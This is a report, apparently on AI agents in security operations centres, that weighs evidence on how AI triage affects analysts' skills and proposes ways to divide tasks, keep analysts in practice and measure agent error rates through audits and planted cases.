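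Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other trials of AI and learning, about the same as their own one-week result. Many of those trials tested systems designed for teaching, so the average doesn't show what happens when people use a general assistant to get work done.

### Why some people learned more and others less

Contractor and Reyes studied students, and Shen and Tamkin studied developers. Both studies allowed up to 35 minutes and used an assistant based on GPT-4o, but AI helped the students and held back the developers. The tasks and the incentives both differed. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to their results. Most students used all the time allowed, with or without AI, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's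 developers had good reason to finish quickly.

Other research fits this explanation. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same as those without it. They also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI for help instead of answers, for instance with written guidance or a requirement to take notes. Test scores rose in four of the six, including the Turkish trial.

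A SOC that measures analysts by the number of tickets they close gives them the same incentives as the developers. An analyst with a queue to clear has little reason to ask an AI agent why it ruled out an explanation, even if the answer would teach them something.

The effect of AI assistance on skill may also depend on prior knowledge. Contractor and Reyes report that in a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. A senior lawyer may learn from a draft by comparing it with what they would have written, which a beginner can't do. If triage works the same way, AI-drafted reports could help experienced analysts improve but do little for Tier 1 recruits.

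### How similar these tasks are to triage

| Task | When a person learns of a mistake | How common the target is | How fast the task changes | When people work without the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Years later, if ever, for a missed growth | Adenomas in about one examination in four | Slowly | On days when the AI is off |
| Flying | Often within minutes | Instrument failures are rare | Slowly | After a sudden failure |
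| Programming | Often when the code runs | Errors are common | New libraries appear often | During an outage |
| School mathematics | When someone marks the work | Every problem needs solving | Slowly | In exams |
| Triage | Possibly never for a missed attack | About one alert in 10,000 at the supercomputing centre | Attackers and systems keep changing | During maintenance or an outage |

The main reason for caution in applying the programming result to security analysts is the difference in feedback. Shen and Tamkin's control group learned from error messages that appeared within seconds. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert gets no such message, so manual triage may teach less than manual coding. If so, analysts would lose less learning by using AI for triage. The result probably applies better to writing SIEM queries than to judging whether an alert is an attack, because a faulty query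 often fails visibly.

Colonoscopy is closer to triage in this respect, since a missed growth also goes unnoticed. But a laboratory can confirm the growths that endoscopists remove, and adenomas are common enough for a centre to track detection from routine records. The Polish study needed 1,443 examinations to show a drop in detection. At the supercomputing centre's rate, 1,443 alerts would include an average of 0.14 from successful attacks. A SOC's analysts could therefore lose much of their ability to recognise an attack without any change in the SOC's routine statistics.

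The pilots' faulty instruments are the best comparison for an agent's rare mistakes. An analyst who senses that an agent's report is odd has to check it against the raw logs, and many of the pilots failed to make the equivalent check against another source. The analyst also has less reason to expect a fault than the pilots did, since they knew they were in a test and had three faults in one day. An agent may go months without a serious mistake.

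Attackers, unlike bowels and aircraft, change their behaviour to avoid detection, and organisations keep adding new software, so even senior analysts are always learning part of the job. Failing to learn new skills is therefore a concern for the whole team. Some skill losses also matter less than they would in medicine, because knowledge of an attack method that nobody uses any more has little value.

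The harm from losing unassisted skill depends partly on how often the AI is unavailable. A pilot may have to take over at once, while an analyst whose agent goes offline can often let less urgent tickets wait, though an outage during a serious attack would be much more harmful. Analysts also need some of the same skill when the agent is working. Shen and Tamkin included questions on finding errors because people who supervise AI-written code have to recognise when it is wrong, and those questions produced the widest gap.

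The effect will also depend on the kind of assistant. The eSentire analysts asked for explanations of commands, which resembles the habits associated with high scores among the developers. The university analysts seldom questioned their agent, which looks more like delegation, although they often edited its reports. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because people using agents no longer have to think about what to ask. An agent that closes alerts without review leaves people less involved than any system in these studies did, because the endoscopists still watched the screen while the AI was on and the pilots still sat in the cockpit.

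## Deciding which tasks to hand to AI

An AI assistant's effect on skill depends on which parts of an investigation it takes over, and a SOC can decide about each part separately. One way is to consider what AI does well and where mistakes are dangerous. Hubbard (2026) takes this approach in *The Augmented Analyst*, leaving people to make critical decisions, approve high-stakes actions, check important results and carry out the deepest investigations. He also urges analysts to maintain their technical skills so they can tell when the AI is wrong. But many analysts built those skills by doing the tasks this approach hands to AI, so a SOC also has to consider what each task teaches.

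### Eight steps and four stages

An "impossible traveller" alert is a good example because it is common and usually harmless. It fires when one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. For instance, an accounts clerk might log in from London at 09:02, and the same account might log in from Singapore, almost 11,000 kilometres away, at 09:40. The clerk would have had to travel at about 17,000 kilometres an hour.

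| Step | What the analyst does with this alert | Stage of work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Pull the records of both logins | Acquiring information |
| Add context | Find out who the clerk is, which devices they use and who owns each address | Acquiring information |
| Connect events | Trace what each session did and whether the Singapore address touched other accounts | Analysing information |
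| Form explanations | List what could have caused the pattern and what would tell the causes apart | Analysing information |
| Judge | Decide on benign, uncertain or malicious | Deciding |
| Choose a response | Pick between calling the clerk, ending the sessions and locking the account | Deciding |
| Act | Carry out the response | Acting |
| Write up | Record the evidence and the reason in the ticket | Outside the four stages |

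The stages come from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their main idea is that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the bottom of their scale, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the person.

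A single level of autonomy can't describe the university's triage agent, which ran nearly all the searches but only suggested a verdict and could not take any action. How autonomous a SOC's AI should be is therefore a separate question for each of these tasks.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on people: their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. The model is more useful as a checklist than for making predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

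### Levels of autonomy for a SOC

Mohsin and colleagues adapted this tradition to security in 2025, borrowing from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the AI ranks alerts or recommends steps. At Level 2, it prepares an action, such as isolating a server, and waits for approval. At Level 3, it acts within set limits and refers exceptions to an analyst. At Level 4, analysts mostly audit what it has done.

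They also propose a formula for choosing the level, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1 and w₁ and w₂ are weights:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Trust depends on the quality of the AI's explanations, its past performance and its uncertainty. For example, investigating an attack that exploits an unknown software flaw is complex and risky. If complexity and risk are both 0.9 and each has a weight of 0.5, a trust score of 0.2 gives an autonomy score of 0.28, which is Level 1. Raising trust to 0.75 increases autonomy to about 0.78, which is Level 3.

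At full trust, the formula gives the AI full autonomy on any task, however risky. That is a poor guide when good explanations raise trust, because a language model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect", according to an engineer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Mohsin and colleagues also define human involvement as 1 minus autonomy, so any increase in the AI's autonomy reduces the analyst's involvement by the same amount. The university's agent is a counterexample, because it took over the searching but not the verdict. The formula has no term for what analysts learn, so under it a simple, safe task would go to the AI even if newcomers needed it for practice.

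The researchers illustrated the framework with an AI assistant in exercises on a simulated port, where four attackers faced ten defenders. They report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35% and that investigations took one hour instead of three. Analysts first verified everything the assistant produced and later stepped in only when they thought it necessary. Mohsin and colleagues interpret this as earned trust, but it could also be the start of over-reliance. They don't report how many of the assistant's errors analysts overlooked or how well the analysts worked without it.

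### Five criteria

A SOC can cover the missing considerations by asking five questions about each step.

| Criterion | Question | Answer that favours AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | How often does the step come up in the same form? | Many times a day |
| Ease of checking | How quickly can an analyst confirm the output against its source? | Within seconds |
| Cost of an error | How much harm does a mistake do, and can someone undo it? | Little harm, easily undone |
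| Learning value | What does a person get better at by doing the step? | Nothing they still need to learn |
| Value to analysts | Would analysts miss doing it? | No |

Choosing which tasks to hand to AI is often difficult because dull work can teach. Looking up the owner of a device is tedious, but it also shows a newcomer which departments exist and what their machines normally do. Analysts learn less as they repeat a task, so its learning value depends on who does it. A security chief in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* praised a SIEM that writes its own queries because "I don't need any technical knowledge". An executive loses nothing by this, but a Tier 1 recruit who never writes a query may not learn what the logs contain, and will struggle to notice when the AI has searched the wrong ones.

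The opposite conflict arises when AI is better at work that analysts enjoy. Working out how an attack unfolded from scattered events is among the more absorbing parts of the job, but a machine can compare far more log entries than a person can. Analysts in the port exercises reported that the assistant often spotted links they had missed. Keeping this work for people because they enjoy it would help the attacker. An analyst can still sketch the sequence of events first and then compare it with the AI's version.

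Analysts can hand part of report writing to AI. One engineer in the interviews said it is "not an analyst's favorite task" and that quality varies as a result. Another engineer's SOC tested language models for writing reports and later put them into regular use. But writing down the reason for a verdict can expose a misunderstanding even when the verdict is correct, as it did for many of the analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested. The AI can therefore format the report and attach the evidence while the analyst writes two sentences on why the alert fired.

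Analysts who stop running searches themselves may find the AI's results harder to check, so a task's rating for ease of checking may be out of date two years after the SOC adopts the AI.

### Applying the criteria in order

Adding up scores for the five criteria would let tedium outweigh danger. It is safer to apply them in this order:

1. Use the cost of an error and the ease of checking to set the most independence the AI may have at each step.
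2. Use learning value to decide which analysts should still do the step themselves, and how often.
3. Use recurrence and the analysts' preferences to decide which of the remaining steps to automate first.

Suppose letting an agent close an alert saves five minutes of work, worth £2.50, and a missed attack costs £50,000. The saving is worthwhile only if the agent adds fewer than one missed attack per 20,000 alerts (50,000 / 2.50). To confirm that with 95% confidence, a SOC would have to recheck about 60,000 closed alerts and find no additional miss, because finding none in n alerts only rules out rates above about 3/n. Few teams could do that for one type of alert, so teams should be slower to hand over verdicts than searches, whose results an analyst can check immediately.

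The ratings below illustrate how the criteria might apply to the impossible-traveller alert. A SOC would need to replace these ratings with its own.

| Step | Recurrence | Ease of checking | Cost of an error | Learning value | Value to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | High | High | Medium | Low after the first weeks | Low |
| Add context | High | Medium | Medium | High for newcomers | Low |
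| Connect events | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Form explanations | Medium | Low | High | High | High |
| Judge | High | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Choose a response | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Act | Low | High | Depends on the action | Low | Low |
| Write up | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |

Collecting evidence is the task most clearly suited to AI. Errors in it are moderately serious because a missing record can mislead every later step, as happened when the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested treated empty searches as signs of innocence. People should keep the task of forming explanations, the clearest case for human work, because a report doesn't show which explanations nobody thought of.

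### One alert, three divisions

In the example, the clerk approved the London login with a prompt on their phone. The Singapore login came from an unfamiliar browser, at an address belonging to a company that rents out servers. An attacker with a stolen password could have rented a server there, or the clerk could have switched on a personal VPN, which sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. The analyst can tell it was an attacker from the mailbox log, which records that eight minutes after the Singapore login, that session created a rule forwarding every message about invoices to an outside address.

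| Step | Junior, day shift | Senior, day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Junior until reliable, then AI | AI | AI |
| Add context | Junior | AI, with corrections from the senior | AI |
| Connect events | Junior first, then AI | AI first, then senior | AI |
| Form explanations | Junior, before seeing the AI's | Senior, with alternatives from the AI | AI drafts, analyst tests |
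| Judge | Junior, then compares with the AI | Senior | Analyst, with doubtful cases left for the day shift |
| Choose a response | Junior proposes, senior approves | Senior | Preset rule for ending sessions, analyst for the rest |
| Act | Senior | AI, once the senior approves | AI ends sessions, analyst does the rest |
| Write up | Junior gives the reason, AI attaches evidence | AI drafts, senior edits | AI drafts, day shift reviews |

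The junior's most important task is to work out that checking the mailbox might help tell a VPN from a thief. If the agent opens its report with the forwarding rule, the junior will reach the right verdict without learning why anyone would check the mailbox. Hubbard describes a tool that suggests questions, such as which users logged in to a machine in the past week, and thinks it could help newer analysts who would otherwise have to find a senior colleague. A junior could get that help and still practise by writing down their own questions before opening the tool's list.

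The senior gains little from finding the forwarding rule by hand. With the evidence assembled, they can check whether the Singapore address has touched other accounts and whether locking the clerk out will stop today's payments. They may still learn from the AI's draft, like the senior patent lawyers in the study that Contractor and Reyes cite. On an unfamiliar system, such as a newly adopted cloud service, the senior should follow the junior's column for a while.

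At night, one analyst may face several alerts with nobody to consult. The SOC can decide in advance how the AI agent will respond when an account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time, and one login is from an unfamiliar device. The agent will then end both sessions and require a new login with approval on the phone. Ending the sessions does not delete any email forwarding rule an attacker may have created, so the analyst still has to finish the investigation.

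SOC staff disagree about automatic action of this kind. One analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* thought delay was more dangerous, because if the AI wrongly locks an account, "the admin can unlock it the next day". Another thought automated actions were too risky. The disagreement is partly about whose account is locked. An accounts clerk is asleep at 3 a.m., but a hospital doctor may be at work and need patient records. The SOC should therefore exempt some accounts from the rule, including those that software uses to run essential services.

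Night shifts give junior analysts the least practice, so a junior who works only nights would learn slowly. Rotating shifts would help, as would leaving some non-urgent night alerts for juniors to investigate by hand the next day.

### Three policies for the whole queue

Deciding which steps to hand to AI for every type of alert takes time, so a SOC may prefer a general policy. The table compares three policies, one of them in two versions, for 40 alerts. It reuses the invented figures of 12 minutes per alert by hand and 7 with AI gathering the evidence. It also assumes that the AI closes 30 of the 40 alerts, that the ten harder ones left over take 15 minutes each, and that an analyst needs one minute to compare a finished verdict with the AI's.

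| Policy | Analyst time for 40 alerts | Practice that analysts keep |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 480 minutes | All steps |
| AI gathers, people judge | 280 minutes | Judging every alert |
| AI closes clear cases, people take the rest | 150 minutes | All steps, on the ten hard alerts |
| People investigate by hand and judge first, AI checks | 520 minutes | All steps |
| AI gathers, people judge first, AI checks | 320 minutes | Judging every alert, without seeing the AI's verdict |

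**AI gathers the information and analysts decide the verdict.** This policy spares analysts the copying they dislike. It has the best support from working SOCs, since analysts at the university adopted such an agent and still changed a third of its verdicts. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* also preferred assistance to automation. But the AI chooses what the analyst sees, and a draft verdict at the top of the report encourages the analyst to agree with it. A person must also review every alert, so a SOC with more alerts than its analysts can read will still leave some unread.

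**AI closes clear cases and people take the rest.** The best argument for this policy is that many alerts now get no human attention. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, that found organisations never investigate 55% of their alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the share at nearly half in many organisations. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts with 10 attacks, analysts who read a random 45% would leave 5.5 attacks unread each day, while the agent wrongly closed only 0.5. The real difference would be smaller, because analysts start with the alerts that look most serious. A SOC could begin by giving the agent only the alerts that nobody reads, so that its analysts would lose no practice.

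Handing over alerts that people do read has greater drawbacks. Analysts see less normal activity, beginners lose their easiest cases, and nobody sees an attack if the agent closes its alert. Responsibility also becomes unclear. One security chief in the interviews asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the manager, the security chief and the vendor as possible answers.

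Positive evidence of a harmless cause is a better test of whether a case is clear than an agent's stated confidence, because an agent can be confidently wrong. An impossible-traveller alert might qualify as clear if both logins came from known devices and the distant address belongs to the company's own VPN. A fixed rule can check those facts without a language model and will produce the same result every time.

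**People judge first and AI checks.** The analyst commits to a verdict before seeing the AI's, which keeps the analyst in practice and the verdict independent. The AI can then catch attacks that a tired person dismissed. Suppose the analyst misses 10% of attacks, the AI misses 5%, and the SOC looks again whenever either suspects one. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.5%. If the analyst also misses every attack the AI misses, both miss 5%, still half of what the analyst would miss alone. But the extra alarms take time, and an analyst who expects a check may become careless. When analysts also gather the evidence by hand, this policy is slower than using no AI.

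Having the AI gather the evidence but hide its verdict avoids most of that delay. In the table, this takes 40 minutes more than showing the verdict at once, which is reasonable for training juniors but probably too much to justify hiding the verdict on every alert. No study has yet tested this arrangement in a working SOC. For impossible-travel alerts, a SOC could use a fixed rule to close those caused by its own VPN, have the AI gather evidence on the rest, and hide the verdict only from juniors and on a sample of the seniors' cases.

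### Pressure from faster attacks

SOCs may feel they have to decide quickly which tasks to hand to AI. In September 2026, David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. Nobody had observed a large rise at that point, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

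The agency's warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that lets AI agents run attacks. According to its account of the incidents, quoted by Whitehouse in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), agents searched organisations' internet-facing services for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down, and some attackers gained a foothold for further attacks. The weaknesses and tools were familiar, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 1 December the agency added, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the leading AI models changes every organisation's risk calculation.

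These warnings support handing more triage to AI. If an attacker can try many systems within minutes, an alert that waits two hours in a queue may be read too late to help. Competition adds to the pressure. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* quotes an engineer at a large security provider as saying that "the pressure to adopt is immense".

The main reply is that speed matters more for containment, which means stopping an attacker from doing further damage, than for every verdict. A SOC can end the clerk's sessions within a minute and take another half hour to decide what happened. The escalation threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir use shows when it makes sense to contain first, if we replace the loss from a false positive with the harm from acting wrongly, and the loss from a false negative with the harm from waiting during a real attack.

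If a needless login costs £5 of the clerk's time and leaving an attacker in the mailbox costs £5,000, ending the session is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 5 / (5 + 5,000), or about 0.1%, so a weak suspicion is enough. If wrongly taking a sales server offline costs £20,000 and waiting during an attack costs £50,000, the probability must exceed about 29%, so shutting down the server calls for an investigation first.

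Fast containment carries risks. In the port exercises, the time to respond to attacks fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes when the assistant could isolate machines and block addresses, but analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks. Marcio Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, examines how attackers can also manipulate automated responses to disrupt an organisation, and calls for limits on what those responses can do. Failure is riskier for a defender's agent, which may take down the service it was protecting, than for an attacker's agent, which can try again.

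The reply is also incomplete, because containment can start only after something has marked an alert as suspicious. A SOC with thousands of unread alerts still needs to sort them quickly, and AI can help by moving likely attacks to the front of the queue without closing the rest. The incidents in the November warning began on internet-facing services, where containment may mean taking a public website offline. For such incidents, Whitehouse's priority is for organisations to get control of the systems they expose to the internet and be ready to detect and respond. Fixing a known weakness before an agent finds it prevents the alert without taking triage practice away from analysts.

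## Keeping analysts in practice and testing whether it works

Analysts keep only the skills they go on using, however a SOC divides triage. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show why managers may let practice lapse. A better automated checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so training people brings less benefit while the checker works, and the organisation in the model cuts training. In one simulation, the organisation with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8% and 75.0%. These results depend on the assumptions Gan and Gan chose, but they show that cutting practice can look sensible until the AI is unavailable. Retraining after a failure takes time to help, so a SOC has to schedule practice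 in advance.

### Seven practices and their cost

The time estimates below use the earlier invented figures of 12 minutes per alert by hand, 7 minutes with AI, and 40 alerts a shift. They assume a four-week month of 20 shifts and exclude the time needed to prepare exercises.

| Practice | Extra time per analyst | Tested in security work? | Tested elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift a month without AI | 3.3 hours a month | No | Only observational studies of pilots |
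| Own verdict first, on ten alerts a shift | 3.3 hours a month | No | Yes, for immediate decisions, with mixed results |
| A four-hour simulated attack each quarter | 1.3 hours a month | One small study of students, without a comparison group | Yes, in medicine |
| Two planted cases a week | 1.6 hours a month | No | Yes, in visual search, with mixed results |
| Three months of manual work for newcomers | 200 hours, once | No | Only indirectly |
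| AI as a tutor, 20 minutes a shift | 6.7 hours a month | No | Yes, in schools and cancer diagnosis |
| Half a day a week of hunting or rule writing | 16 hours a month | No | No |

With these figures, AI saves each analyst about 67 hours a month. The first four practices would use about 10 of those hours, and rotation another 16. A SOC has time for this unless it has already filled the saved hours with more tickets.

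### Shifts and cases without AI

Some industries have legal minimums for practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and all operators take an annual test. To fly, airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. *The Watch Problem*, a blog post from the IT company WWT, criticises SOCs for having nothing comparable.

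These minimums keep people active in the job but don't require them to do it without automation. America's aviation regulator does require pilots to requalify regularly in flying by hand, as WWT points out. But on ordinary flights it has only encouraged airlines to let pilots practise this, and in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator could not easily tell how often pilots did so. A SOC that wants its analysts to practise working manually should therefore log when they do.

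In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience. That supports regular practice, although pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. The Polish colonoscopy study is less encouraging because doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If AI caused that fall, a few manual shifts might not prevent a similar decline in a SOC.

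Manual shifts also provide little practice with attacks. In the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, 40 alerts chosen at random contain 0.4 attacks on average. Analysts mainly practise searching and recognising normal activity, and to practise recognising it they need some of the alerts that the agent would have closed. The SOC should assign the cases, because analysts who pick their own may choose easy ones. Some analysts will probably consult the AI even on manual shifts, as many developers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

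### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

An analyst who commits to a verdict before seeing the AI's has to judge the evidence, and can then learn from any disagreement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

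When the AI was wrong, people shown its suggestion right away got the ingredient right in only 8% of answers, compared with 49% for people without AI. The three obstacles worked about equally well and raised accuracy to 27%, recovering a little under half of what was lost to the wrong suggestions. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a SOC shouldn't choose between designs on analysts' preferences alone.

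The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three similar designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

A SOC could also keep the analyst's judgement and the AI's separate, so that the analyst never sees the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides when they disagree. Using recorded decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake detection, they calculated that this arrangement would be right 4.45 percentage points more often than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points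 worse than giving advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. That is a serious drawback for a SOC that wants people to catch the AI's rare errors.

These experiments measured decisions made on the spot, so they don't show whether judging first preserves skill. It probably preserves some, since the analyst keeps practising judgement. But a busy analyst can click "benign" every time without thinking. Requiring a one-sentence reason would at least make that visible.

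### Simulated attacks

Exercises let analysts investigate attacks that they might not otherwise see for years. In *Toss If Perishable*, Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) built two exercises, one on data theft and one on ransomware, by attacking a network of 15 virtual machines and saving the records. They ran five sessions with 25 student trainees. Each session lasted three to four hours and included a short lecture, an investigation, a written report and an explanation of one possible solution.

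The trainees used no SOC tools. They had to ask for each piece of evidence, and in the first exercise a researcher asked why they wanted it before handing it over. This makes people practise deciding what to look for next, the part of an investigation that a triage agent takes over. In the first exercise, 7 of 16 trainees showed that they understood the whole attack. The second exercise was so much harder that nobody would have met the same standard.

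Trainees liked the exercises, and one who had already worked in a SOC said they demanded more independent thought than earlier training. But Hahn and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't retest anyone later. They call investigative reasoning "non-perishable", based on conversations with SOC staff who thought it outlasts knowledge of particular tools. The research on forgetting and the simulator test of airline pilots suggest otherwise, so one session is unlikely to be enough.

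The stronger evidence comes from medicine, where a meta-analysis cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Cyberbit, which sells security exercises, recommends using simulation on real commercial tools to teach beginners what they used to learn from working the queue. Exercises without tools focus on reasoning, while exercises with the SOC's own SIEM also prepare analysts for an outage, so a SOC has reason to use both.

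The staff needed to run an exercise are easy to overlook. Hahn and colleagues had about one researcher in the room per trainee, although a SOC that wasn't collecting research data could manage with fewer. When the researchers moved requests for evidence to a chat tool, trainees stopped overhearing and learning from each other's discussions. A weakness that is harder to fix is that people in an exercise know there is an attack to find, so they practise investigating it but not noticing it among hundreds of harmless alerts.

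### Known cases planted in the queue

Planted cases address that weakness. Airports use software that inserts a recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was fictional. At many airports, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

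A SOC could plant two kinds of case: a simulated attack with matching log records, and an AI report with a wrong verdict or missing evidence. Analysts should know that the SOC does this, and someone on each shift needs a list of the planted cases so that no one shuts down a real server in response to one.

Poorly made cases teach people to spot the fake instead of the threat. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one airport to which fake threats had been added. In about a third, the threat looked badly placed or the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. In a SOC, the equivalent giveaway would be an alert about a machine that doesn't appear in any other log.

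It's less clear that planted cases make people more vigilant. They did in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, but the researchers added 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials. An analyst who checks 50 of the agent's verdicts a day would need about ten planted cases a day to match that proportion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts to reduce missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan. At two cases a week, a SOC should expect a useful measurement and some practice, but little effect on everyday attention.

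### Manual work and AI tutoring for newcomers

A SOC can have recruits triage by hand before giving them the AI agent. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied did something similar by reserving its agent for experienced analysts, but nobody compared these analysts with recruits who started with AI.

Harmless alerts can be part of the training. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports that volunteers who practised on bags without threats became better at telling threats from harmless items. Recruits still need a senior analyst to tell them when they are wrong, because the queue usually doesn't show it. They also need variety, so that repetitive alerts don't burn them out. A fixed three-month period would hold back fast learners and release slow ones too early, so each step is better handed over once the recruit can do it reliably.

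AI can also teach recruits to triage alerts. A tutoring agent would withhold its verdict, ask the recruit what evidence could separate two explanations, offer a hint if needed, and then compare its reasons with the recruit's. The Turkish mathematics trial suggests that hints can avoid most of the harm that ready answers do. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help only while learning to diagnose cancer later scored 71.0% without it, compared with 67.8% for people who had never had it. A strict ban on AI during training could therefore lead recruits to learn somewhat less.

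What recruits ask an AI tutor for may affect how much they learn. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) randomly assigned learners to different versions of an assistant or to no AI. Access to AI didn't significantly lower later test scores on average, but people who asked for complete answers more often did worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where independent reasoning was more closely linked to later skill than the number of requests for help. Weaker learners may ask for more answers, so neither link proves that asking caused the lower scores. It would still be prudent to have recruits attempt a case before the tutor reveals anything, and to have a senior analyst check the tutor's lessons for errors that a beginner would struggle to notice.

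### Threat hunting and writing detection rules

Analysts can use some of the time an assistant saves them for work that exercises the same skills as triage. A threat hunter starts with a guess about an attacker and works out what the logs would contain, and what would be missing, if the guess were true. An analyst who writes a detection rule has to predict which activity will match it, then sees which harmless events also trigger it.

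Binary Defense's *The Analyst's New Job Description* predicts that threat hunting will become analysts' primary work, but says it used to happen only when the queue was clear, "which was approximately never". If rotating analysts into hunting fails, the most likely reason is that the queue still leaves no time for it. Rotation could also fail because senior staff take all the interesting hunts or the AI runs every search. Hunters often find nothing and can't tell whether there was anything to find, so colleagues could leave traces of a simulated attack for them. Rotation is often recommended, but no one has tested whether it preserves triage skill.

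### Why random audits are poor practice

A SOC whose agent closes alerts should recheck a random sample of the closed alerts to learn how often the agent is wrong. The sample contains too few attacks for these checks to also count as practice for analysts.

In the earlier example, the agent closes 941 alerts a day, of which an average of 0.5 are real attacks. Someone who checks 50 of the closed alerts a day would see 50 × 0.5 / 941 ≈ 0.027 missed attacks a day, or one about every 38 working days. If ten analysts shared those checks equally, each would see one about every 376 working days. They may also fail to recognise it, since analysts in Bono's phishing trial caught only 54% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared. At that rate, the whole team would find one about every 70 working days.

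Audits are slow even for testing the agent. By the rule of three, a SOC that finds no misses in n random checks can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/n. This is because the chance of finding no misses at a true rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. To show that the agent wrongly closes fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts, the SOC therefore needs about 3,000 checks without a miss, which takes 60 working days at 50 checks a day.

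The agent in the example meets that standard, with about one miss per 1,900 closed alerts. But there is about an 80% chance that 3,000 checks would include at least one miss, and after one miss the SOC would need about 4,700 checks in total to reach the same conclusion. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss. If they catch 54% of misses, 3,000 clean checks show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 540.

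Planted cases give a result much sooner than the audit. Ten analysts who each get two a week complete 100 in five weeks. If they catch 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Over the same five weeks, the audit would come across an average of 0.7 missed attacks. A SOC still needs the audit, because planted cases test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody anticipated.

Real misses are rare, but when an audit finds one, the whole team can use it for practice. WWT points to the conferences at which surgical teams reconstruct how patients died. A SOC could similarly give every analyst the original alert, ask for a verdict and then reveal what happened.

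### What to measure before and after adoption

A SOC should take its first measurements before it introduces the AI, because it can't recover them later.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy and time | Unfamiliar alerts from the SOC's own network, with the AI off and the SIEM on | Reused or unusually easy cases |
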